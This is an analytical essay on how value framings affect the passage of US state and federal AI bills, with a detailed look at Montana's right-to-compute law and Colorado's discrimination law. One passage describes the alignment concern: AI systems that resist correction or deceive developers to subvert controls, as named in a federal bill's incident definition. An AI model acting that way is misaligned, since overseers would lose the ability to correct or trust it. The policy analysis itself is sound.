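# Liberty, Rights and Safety Arguments in the Passage of AI Legislation

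## The framings, and why a passed bill does not show that its framing worked

Congress and the fifty state legislatures both make artificial intelligence (AI) law in the United States, but the states have so far done most of the regulating. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of early state lawmaking by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports that states considered nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022. Those bills dealt with matters such as job interviews, insurance prices and police use of facial recognition. More recent bills also cover the companies that build the most capable models.

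Much of the debate over these bills is about values: liberty, civil rights, economic growth, safety, and whether a state or Washington should decide. Advocates on every side would like to know which of these arguments win votes. Looking at which bills passed is a poor way to find out because of how legislatures work.

### What framing means

Advocates frame a bill by choosing which problem to say it solves and which values to say are at stake. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. For example, an advocate can present the same hiring software as a source of racial bias or as a tool that a small business should be free to use.

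Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1984. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72%. When the researchers described the same two programs by the number who would die, only 22% chose the certain option. Only the description had changed, so the wording must account for the reversal. Entman also warns that a frame in a text may not influence its audience, because people's existing beliefs affect what they notice.

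### Five framings

Five framings recur in debates over AI bills. The sentences in the right-hand column are invented.

| Framing | The argument | How a legislator might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Government should not restrict people's ownership or use of computers and AI. | "What I run on my own machine is none of the state's business." |
| Rights | Law should protect people against wrongs done through AI, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. | "Nobody should lose a job to a biased program." |
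| Innovation | Regulation would slow technical progress, growth or competition with China. | "Pass this and the next great AI company will start in Shenzhen." |
| Safety | Law should prevent harm from AI, whether to children and consumers now or on a catastrophic scale later. | "We test airplanes before they carry passengers." |
| Federalism | Either the states or the national government is the proper body to make the rules. | "Our voters sent us here to protect them, and Congress should not stop us." |

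The same people often make liberty and innovation arguments, but the two rest on different grounds. Someone who objects to a rule because it restricts liberty would object even if it did no economic harm. The innovation argument is a prediction that the rule will do such harm, so evidence that it does little would count against the argument. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found both arguments in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who treats markets as a moral good and regulation as an obstacle to growth. They compared it with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI smarter than humans could wipe out humanity, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which puts justice for marginalized communities first. Both institutes want limits on AI, but for different reasons. Because the comparison uses only one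 text for each outlook, it can show how the arguments differ but not how often legislators use them.

Federalism arguments have been made both for and against a single national standard for AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts that in November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, and that a December executive order sought a "minimally burdensome" national rule. The National Conference of State Legislatures said in a statement quoted by S&P Global (2025) that attempts to override state AI laws "undermine the democratic process." Neither position settles how strict the rules should be, and a person who wants strict rules may favor whichever level of government seems more likely to write them.

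People invoke "rights" both to limit AI regulation and to demand it. A right to compute, as in Montana's Right to Compute Act, is a proposed legal right to own and use computing resources, which government may restrict only for strong reasons. It protects people against the government, whereas a right not to suffer discrimination by an algorithm applies largely to employers, insurers and other private bodies, and needs government to enforce it. The two can conflict. Requiring insurers to test their pricing models for bias protects applicants but restricts what insurers may do with their computers. The two can also align when the government itself uses the algorithm. The Republican sponsor of a 2019 Idaho law on software that assesses defendants before trial warned of "constitutional violations being shrouded in technology," in testimony that Jacobson and colleagues quote. A search of bill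 titles for the word "rights" would therefore mix opposing measures. It is clearer to class a right to use AI without government interference under liberty, and to keep the rights framing for protection against harm.

### The alignment concern

One part of the safety framing is the alignment concern, the worry that a capable AI system will pursue goals its developers or users did not intend and that people may be unable to correct it. Child-safety bills address harm to minors, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm, while consumer protection addresses deceptive, defective or unfair products. A developer may not have intended a chatbot's harmful advice either, but the developer can withdraw the product. The alignment concern also covers systems that might resist or evade such correction.

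Some legislation now describes the concern directly. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, deals with frontier models. These are the most capable models of their time, and laws usually define them by computing power or developer revenue. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The definition also covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), a security problem that can occur even when the model behaves as intended.

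Lawmakers treat these subjects separately. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors limited its override of state law to catastrophic risks and left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in its bulletin *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* that Trump's executive order exempts child-safety measures and that states have increasingly turned to bills on companion chatbots as a safer path. The number of "AI safety" laws could therefore rise steeply without any legislator voting on loss of control.

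### Where a bill can fail, and what a vote records

A bill usually goes first to a committee, and many bills never get a vote there. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes on it. The second chamber must then pass the same text, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. If the second chamber changes the bill, both chambers must agree on the changes. The governor or president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto normally takes more than a simple majority. Even after a bill is signed, a later legislature may amend, delay or repeal the law, and federal law may override a state law.

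"Failed" and "passed" are crude labels. Two bills in a June 2026 tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) had not become law. One, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, had passed the Senate in January. The other, against deceptive AI content about federal candidates, had not moved past introduction. It would be odd to read these as equal defeats for the arguments behind them.

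The method of voting also matters. In a roll call, the clerk records each legislator's vote. In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and the presiding officer judges which side has won, so there is no record of how each member voted. A consent calendar is a list of bills that leaders expect nobody to oppose. The chamber passes them with little or no debate, often all at once. In some legislatures, every bill on the list then gets a unanimous roll call, including bills that few members have read. Such a vote shows that there was no organized opposition, but it is little evidence that a bill's framing persuaded anyone.

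Even a contested roll call does not show why legislators voted as they did. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the Senate's July 2025 decision to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose one. A senator might have voted to strike it to defend state authority in general or to save one particular child-safety law.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

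Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute states that it displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer it. A court may infer preemption because federal rules leave no room for state regulation in a field, nobody could obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Supporters of preemption usually cite uniform rules and federal expertise, while opponents cite policy experiments in the states, democratic accountability, and the role of state courts in compensating injured people.

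A federal floor lets states add stricter rules. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, explains that under the Clean Water Act states may set water standards tougher than the federal ones but not weaker. A federal ceiling forbids stricter rules. The federal meat inspection law bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and the Supreme Court held that it displaced California slaughterhouse rules even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both. A critic of a draft federal AI bill complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," meaning that states would lose the power to set stricter rules.

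A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal law leaves in force. Congress can also attach a sunset, an automatic repeal, which Duke University (2022) lists among the less common provisions on preemption. Savings clauses can protect less than they seem to. The federal car-safety statute provided that compliance with federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which judges make. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause in finding that the statute did not expressly block injury claims against the carmaker. It then held that the federal scheme blocked them by implication, as Adkins and colleagues explain. A legislator who accepts preemption in return for a savings clause similarly risks that courts may find state law blocked despite the clause.

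### Why pass rates mislead

Even if one framing passed far more often than others across several hundred AI bills, that would not show that the framing helped them pass, because sponsors choose framings to suit the chamber. Jacobson and colleagues describe one version of this as "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy area offers the friendliest politics. A sponsor facing a conservative majority has good reason to talk about liberty, and if the bill passes, the majority alone may explain why.

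When advocates change their argument for a bill, other things that affect its passage can change too. In Idaho, advocates shifted their emphasis from racial bias to transparency before the 2019 bill passed unanimously, but an amendment had also removed the duty to show that the software was free of bias, and a bail-industry group had helped draft the bill. Political pressure from outside the legislature may also defeat a bill whose framing was persuasive. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah among the administration's tactics against state AI laws.

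Party control alone can make one framing look more effective than another. In a hypothetical legislature, members introduce 100 AI bills, half with a liberty framing and half with a rights framing. Bills from the majority party pass 40% of the time and bills from the minority party 10% of the time, whatever the framing. Because the majority party prefers liberty arguments, liberty-framed bills pass more often.

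| Sponsor | Liberty-framed bills | Passed | Rights-framed bills | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority party | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Minority party | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All | 50 | 17 (34%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |

Liberty-framed bills pass 34% of the time and rights-framed bills 16%, but the framing has no effect. The majority party sponsors 80% of the liberty bills and 20% of the rights bills, and its bills pass at a rate 30 percentage points higher than the minority's. Multiplying the 60-point difference in sponsorship by that 30-point advantage (0.6 × 0.3) gives 0.18, which is the entire gap between the two pass rates. If the minority party became the majority and every member introduced the same bills with the same speeches, the two pass rates would swap.

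Comparing bills within each party removes the false effect here, but other differences between bills could still create one. Majority-party bills with a liberty framing might be weaker or have more industry support. The comparison can also hide a real effect if the liberty argument persuaded majority members to sponsor a bill, because it holds the sponsor's party constant.

It is unclear how much party control matters in practice. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote after a debate centered on discrimination. The law would count as a win for the rights framing in any tally, but that framing did not win over a bloc of Republicans and at most helped keep Democrats united. However, Jacobson and colleagues cite research by Parinandi and colleagues (2024) in which one party's control of the whole state government did not appear to explain which states adopted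 AI legislation, while individual legislators' party and ideology played a growing role.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Bill records show what passed, in what words and by what margin. A single record can disprove a claim of impossibility, such as the claim that no conservative legislature will enact a safety law. But the records cannot show how much an argument contributed to a bill's passage, as opposed to the bill's text, sponsor and lobbying. Records of enacted laws alone also omit any bills that an unpopular framing may have killed. Jacobson and colleagues, who studied only enacted measures, acknowledge this limit.

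Hearing transcripts and voting records can together show the order of events, such as whether a legislator objected before or after an amendment. This order can make one explanation more plausible than others. But the reasons legislators give in public may differ from the reasons for their votes.

Experiments directly address the problem that sponsors choose their own framings. If researchers randomly assign which message each legislator receives, the sponsors' habits and the party in power cannot explain an average difference in response larger than chance would produce. But the response measured is usually a small one, such as opening an email, and we can only guess whether the same message would change a vote on a real bill.

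A survey that randomly varies the wording of a question can show that an argument changes respondents' opinions, at least briefly. An ordinary poll, which asks everyone the same question, describes opinion, but its results partly reflect the question. Entman cites survey research on AIDS in which most respondents supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Neither kind of survey shows that legislators will follow public opinion.

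Election spending shows what organized groups want and how much they will pay for it. Its effect on results is hard to isolate because some donors back candidates who were going to win anyway, and others put their money into the closest races. The advertisements they buy may not mention AI, in which case, even if the money won the race, the victory would not show how voters respond to arguments about AI.

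## Bill records: laws protecting a right to compute

Montana became the first state to enact a right to compute when Governor Greg Gianforte signed Senate Bill 212 on April 16, 2025. Legislators in several other states have since introduced bills modeled on it. The records of these bills are early evidence of how the liberty framing fares in legislative votes.

### Montana's act, clause by clause

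The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) begins with the innovation framing that computing drives economic growth and gives the country an edge over "adversarial nations." Legislators then acknowledge that industry leaders see high risks to health and safety in some uses of powerful computers. Liberty comes third, in a complaint that governments "increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on owning and using computing resources.

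In its findings, the legislature says that the Montana constitution's rights to property and free expression "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. This finding does not bind the courts, which decide what the constitution means, but a judge may give it weight.

Under the central clause, government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." The act defines both terms broadly. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and even analog tools. Government actions include state, county and city laws, ordinances, permits and administrative practices. The act does not affect federal law or intellectual property law.

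A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- addressing deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing nuisances, in the legal sense, from data centers

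The list is open-ended. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is not on it, but the state could argue that it qualifies.

Under a separate section, anyone who uses a critical AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The duty is light because the operator writes the policy after deploying the system, a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough, and the section provides for no inspection or penalty. A system counts as critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision," which the act does not define.

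An earlier version went further, and the title on the last page of the enrolled bill still shows "shutdown capabilities" next to its replacement, "a risk management policy." A shutdown requirement would have addressed one part of the alignment concern, whether people can take back control from an AI system. The only amendment listed in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) came in a Senate committee on February 25, so the committee presumably replaced the wording. LegiScan still describes the act as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure."

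### How the test changes a court case

American courts ordinarily uphold an economic regulation if it has a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Challengers have to show that it has none, and few succeed. Montana's act uses a much tougher test, strict scrutiny, which courts mostly reserve for laws that burden fundamental rights or classify people by race. Under strict scrutiny the government has to justify the restriction, and it often loses. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the government's burden as proving "a legitimate interest." That understates the test, since even ordinary review requires a legitimate interest.

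Suppose a Montana town bans any building with more than fifty servers because neighbors complain about fan noise. Under ordinary review, a judge would ask whether the council could reasonably believe that fewer servers would mean less noise, and the ban would almost certainly survive. Under the act, the town could probably still show a compelling interest, because the act lists data center nuisances as one. But the town would also have to show that no milder rule would work, and a decibel limit would reduce the noise without banning quiet servers.

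The test is hardest to meet for a rule against a harm that has not yet happened. A town can measure noise, but an agency that wanted to restrict the training of a frontier model because people might lose control of it would have to rely on experiments, smaller incidents and forecasts to show that the restriction was "demonstrably necessary."

The central clause refers to restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." A court could read this as describing every restriction on computing, or as a condition that a challenger must first prove. The phrase "for lawful purposes" is also a weak point, because a use that the legislature outlaws may lose all protection.

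A later legislature could also repeal the act or pass a law that conflicts with it, and courts generally give effect to the newer and more specific statute. Counties, cities and state agencies have no such power, so the act constrains them most. If Montana's courts accepted the finding that the constitution protects computing, the legislature could not override that protection with an ordinary law.

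### From cryptocurrency mining to a model bill

The act grew out of a 2023 law on cryptocurrency mining, in which people run computers to process transactions and earn new coins. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) bars local governments from excluding mining businesses from industrial zones or imposing requirements on them that data centers do not face. Local governments also may not prevent mining at home, except through existing noise ordinances. A companion provision, Montana Code Annotated's *Digital asset mining ratemaking* (2023), bars the state's utility regulator from setting "unduly discriminatory" electricity rates for miners. The 2025 act extends beyond mining and applies a general test to restrictions on any kind of computing.

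Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* traces SB 212 to the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Daniel Zolnikov, sits on its board and calls himself a "liberty-minded Republican." He complained of "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and wanted to show that Montana had gone the other way. But Zolnikov and Montana's other legislators supported some regulation alongside a right to compute. Zolnikov also sponsored privacy laws, and in the same session the legislature passed limits on deepfakes and on the government's use of AI.

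The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted its own version, the *Right to Compute Act*, on August 11, 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). The model repeats most of Montana's text word for word but omits the duty on operators of critical infrastructure. It keeps the clause that counts requiring a risk management policy as a compelling interest, so a state that adopted the model unchanged could still impose the duty later.

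### The votes in Montana

The party totals below come from Olness and Dietrich (2025), in *Senate Bill 212*, a page of the Montana Free Press legislative tracker.

| Vote in 2025 | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, final vote, March 1 | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| House Business and Labor Committee, March 21 | 20–0 | 12–0 | 8–0 |
| House, second reading, March 27 | 61–39 | 58–0 | 3–39 |
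| House, final vote, March 28 | 61–38 | 58–0 | 3–38 |

Supporters often call the bill bipartisan. The James Madison Institute's article refers to "strong bipartisan votes," which is accurate for the Senate but misleading for the House. All eight Democrats on the House committee voted for the bill, but six days later only three Democrats in the whole chamber did, so at least five of the eight must have switched.

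The House did not amend the bill, so Democrats in both chambers voted on the same text with the same liberty findings. The bill's framing therefore cannot explain why Senate Democrats supported it and House Democrats opposed it. House Democrats may have heard from opponents after the committee vote, or their leaders may have taken a position, but the roll calls do not record reasons. All 90 Republicans who voted at the final stage in either chamber supported the bill. They may have found the liberty arguments appealing, or they may have been loyal to a Republican sponsor. Republicans had enough votes to pass the bill alone.

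The timing may also have helped. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the push for state AI regulation was slowing that spring. It attributes this to fear of foreign competition, especially after the release of the Chinese DeepSeek model, and to the policy change under President Trump.

### Two attempts in New Hampshire

Rep. Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire Republican, sponsored two measures with much the same argument and very different results.

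CACR 6 would have amended the New Hampshire constitution to provide that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed." The docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025) shows that the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing in February 2025 and voted 17–0 in November to recommend rejecting the measure. The House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026.

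On the same day, the House received HB 1124, an ordinary bill similar to Montana's act. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) records a 15–0 vote for it in the Commerce and Consumer Affairs Committee on March 3 and passage by voice vote in the House on March 11. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 5–0 to refer the bill to interim study, and the full Senate agreed by voice vote on May 14. Interim study, in which a committee examines a bill after the session, is often a polite way to shelve it, and the referral ended HB 1124's progress for the year.

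The House thus rejected one right to compute and approved another within nine weeks, both times without recorded dissent. The most obvious difference is legal form. A constitutional amendment would have bound later legislatures, and in New Hampshire it needs three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters. HB 1124 needed only a simple majority, and it listed interests that would justify restrictions. The choice of committee may also have mattered. The judiciary committees of both chambers rejected the idea, while a commerce committee approved it, as did Montana's business committee earlier. Four committees are too few to establish a pattern, but the results fit the "subsystem shopping" that Jacobson and colleagues describe.

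The dockets give no reasons for these decisions, but the supporters' testimony shows which arguments they thought would persuade legislators. In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026) told the House committee on ALEC's behalf that AI rules would burden small businesses and that the bill respected New Hampshire's tradition of defending property and individual liberty. Morabito also said the bill would move the burden of proof from citizens to the government and keep regulators focused on "tangible, proven threats." In April, ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) added arguments about competition with China and the bill's fit with President Trump's AI policy. In both letters, ALEC's representatives denied that the bill would let bad actors escape the law, so they evidently expected that objection.

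The House passed HB 1124 by voice vote on the consent calendar, Business NH Magazine reports, but ALEC Action told senators in its letter that the House had approved the bill "unanimously." In New Hampshire, any member can ask to take a bill off that calendar for debate, and evidently none did.

A roll call from the same week suggests that the voice vote could have hidden substantial disagreement. The House voted 185–156 against a bill to create a special electricity rate class for data centers and other large users, so many of the members who did not contest a broad right to compute were willing to regulate data centers when they had to vote on a specific rule.

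### Ohio, South Carolina and a changing climate

Ohio's HB 392, introduced in the summer of 2025, and South Carolina's H. 4657 would both combine a right to compute with risk management policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure. *Right to compute explained*, a spring 2026 survey of these bills by Barkley and Chinault, lists both as introduced but not passed. Ohio's bill had received a hearing, where a witness from the Buckeye Institute supported it. It will lapse with the current General Assembly unless both chambers pass it by the end of 2026. In April 2026, ALEC Action still described Montana as the only state with such a law.

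Public anger about data centers has made a right to compute harder to promote. Bernard, who tracks data center bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) that about 11% of bills in the 2026 sessions offered new or larger incentives for data centers, compared with about 32% of the bills Bernard had reviewed a year earlier.

### Whom the laws protect

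Critics object that these laws address a problem that doesn't exist, since Americans already own and use computers freely. In its preamble, the Montana legislature complains mostly of restrictions that governments "propose." The critics argue that the laws mainly benefit the companies that do face regulation, namely AI developers and data center operators.

Barkley and Chinault, who work at the pro-technology Abundance Institute, reply that a right may need explicit protection once a new technology becomes a target of regulation. They imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, but their real examples concern businesses. One is California's SB 1047, which would have regulated AI systems partly by the computing power used to train them. They concede that the bill's thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers, but argue that it would have set a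 precedent for lower thresholds. They also say Colorado's AI law draws small businesses into compliance. They stress that fraud and other harmful conduct would remain illegal, and that Montana kept safeguards for critical infrastructure.

The reply answers the charge that the laws permit anything, but it gives little evidence that individuals faced restrictions. The supporters' stronger argument is that an explicit right could stop such restrictions before anyone enacts them. Whether that justifies the right depends largely on how many useful rules the same test would block. Disputes over data centers provide the first signs.

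### The act in practice

No court appears to have decided a case under Montana's act, but the act has made some local officials cautious. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Yellowstone County, residents demanded that the county stop it. The chair of the county commission told Vanderby, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (*How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, 2026).

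It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the act. A citizens' initiative to require voter approval for data centers met two obstacles, neither related to a right to compute. When the county sought a ruling on the initiative, its lawyer cited a state Supreme Court decision about wind farms, according to *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026). The initiative then failed in court because organizers had missed a deadline for signatures, as KXLF's *Judge rules deadline has passed for signatures for Yellowstone County data center* reports.

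In July 2026, despite the act, Missoula County's commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium on building or expanding data centers. In November they told their staff to draft permanent rules, according to *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations* (Fairbanks, 2026).

The first real test may come from CubCloud AI's lawsuit against the city of Missoula. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the city council broadened its definition of a data center in October 2026 to close what city staff called a "loophole." The old rules had allowed computing equipment that took up less than half of a building. CubCloud AI, a local company, used about 20% of its space for such equipment, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The new definition prevents the company from expanding.

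CubCloud sued on November 4. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative legal group in Arizona, represents the company through the Big Sky Legal Project. CubCloud argues that the ordinance serves no compelling interest and is not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The first argument looks weaker, because the act itself recognizes an interest in preventing data center nuisances. On the second, the city would have to explain why it needs to restrict a company with so little equipment when it could limit noise or pollution directly. The city attorney has said that Missoula will defend the ordinance.

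## Bill records: AI laws framed as protecting people's rights

Between 2024 and 2026, four other states considered AI bills framed as protecting people's rights. Colorado enacted a broad law and replaced it before its requirements took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas lawmakers narrowed theirs before passing it, and Florida's House refused to hold a vote on that state's bill.

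### How a discrimination duty works

The bills in Colorado, Virginia and Texas all began with a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's SB 24-205 set out the duty in most detail. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the bill required developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them, to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination by high-risk systems. A system counted as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or medical care.

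The law's definition of discrimination covered unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment. For example, a hiring program might shortlist 30 of every 100 men who apply and 18 of every 100 women. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the program had no data on applicants' sex, because it had learned to score people with career breaks lower. In American employment law, such a gap is called disparate impact. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for closer scrutiny. The gap alone does not prove a violation, because the employer may be able to show that the job requires whatever the program measures.

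Under SB 24-205, the employer would have had to look for the gap, mainly through an impact assessment describing the system's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk. The act also required the employer to review the system every year, tell applicants about it, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. If the employer discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A company that did all this was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant who wanted to sue would have had to rely on older discrimination laws.

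### Colorado's 2024 law

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's Democratic sponsor, worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for the two states. He went ahead alone after Connecticut's governor, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that Rodriguez, after conceding that the bill had started out much broader, told the Senate, "At the core of this bill is high-risk discrimination."

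Few witnesses wanted the bill as it stood. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists one supporter at the House committee hearing. The state's main labor federation and a Denver business chamber opposed the bill, while the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, bankers, insurers and technology groups asked for amendments. The attorney general's office was neutral but had worried that the bill's protections were too weak, according to The Sum & Substance. Counting witnesses for and against would not show that some critics wanted more regulation and others less.

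The Senate first passed the bill 23–11. The House then passed its version 41–22, with Democrats voting 39–6 in favor and Republicans 16–2 against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). The Senate approved the House's version 28–7, with six Republicans and one Democrat opposed.

Gov. Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the bill "with reservations." In a letter quoted in the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* (2024), Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to preempt state rules. These innovation and federalism arguments concerned the law's burdens, but Polis also criticized its aim, objecting that it was "regulating the results of AI systems use, regardless of intent." He may also have had unstated reasons for signing, such as avoiding a fight with the Senate Democratic leader.

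### Colorado's replacement, and where it stands

Within a month of the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser had publicly committed to revising the law. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Lawmakers later moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

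On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to the complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), companies facing liability would adjust their systems by race or sex until the disparities disappeared, which would itself be discrimination. The department also challenged an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Defenders of the law can reply that it covered only "unlawful" impact, so a disparity with a legitimate explanation needed no correction. No court has decided the question yet.

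Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the replacement had wider support than the original law.

| Vote | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage | 23–11 | 34–1 |
| House | 41–22 | 57–6 |
| Senate, final passage | 28–7 | 34–1 |

The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. In the hiring example, the employer would no longer have to look for the gap between men and women. It would have to tell applicants that it uses the program and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the program's role in plain language. A rejected applicant could correct wrong personal data and ask a human to reconsider. The attorney general still enforces the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation according to ArentFox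 Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action.

The sponsors changed their argument along with the text. They still framed the bill as protecting a right, but the right was now to an explanation. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), they said that people denied a home or a job "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision," and that businesses would find the rules reasonable.

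The replacement bill passed by larger majorities than the 2024 bill, but legislators faced a different choice, so the margins don't show that the new argument won more votes. In 2024, a legislator who disliked regulation could vote no to keep Colorado free of it, but a no vote in 2026 would have left the stricter law in place, weeks before it was due to take effect. Several Republican senators sponsored the replacement, whereas the 2024 bill had only Democratic sponsors.

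As of early December 2026, the 2024 duties have never applied, and the new ones do not start until January 1, 2027. The attorney general must adopt rules by the same date, but business and consumer groups are still contesting the draft rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups have asked for stronger rules.

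Even then, enforcement may have to wait. An April 27 court order, which the parties requested, bars the attorney general from pursuing violations of the 2024 law or any replacement passed in the same session. It covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to make that request and had not done so by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket. The order's wording does not limit its protection to xAI. Unless the judge changes the order, companies will owe the new duties from January 1, but the state will not be able to punish them for violations during the period it covers.

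### Virginia's veto

Virginia's HB 2094 resembled Colorado's 2024 law. Del. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat, introduced it to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing, employment and health care. It would have required deployers to have a risk management plan or follow a recognized framework, and the attorney general would have enforced it through civil penalties. Democrats held very narrow majorities in both chambers, and the bill "narrowly passed" both in February 2025, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025).

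Gov. Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, calling it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" that would hold back economic growth. His veto message focused on startups and small businesses. The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts the compliance cost for AI developers at nearly $30 million, but that total gives little indication of the burden on any one small company.

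In his veto message, Youngkin endorsed AI governance in general and pointed to safeguards his administration had already put in place, according to Reed Smith's *Veto means no new AI regulation for the data center capital*. ALEC Action (2025) had urged a veto on similar grounds, arguing that Virginia could rely on its existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws. Opponents could make this argument while accepting the bill's aim of preventing discrimination by software.

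Lawyers regarded HB 2094 as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025), but Governor Youngkin still vetoed it. The veto message doesn't show whether the concessions were too small for him or he would have vetoed any new duty on private companies and cited its cost.

### Texas's narrower law

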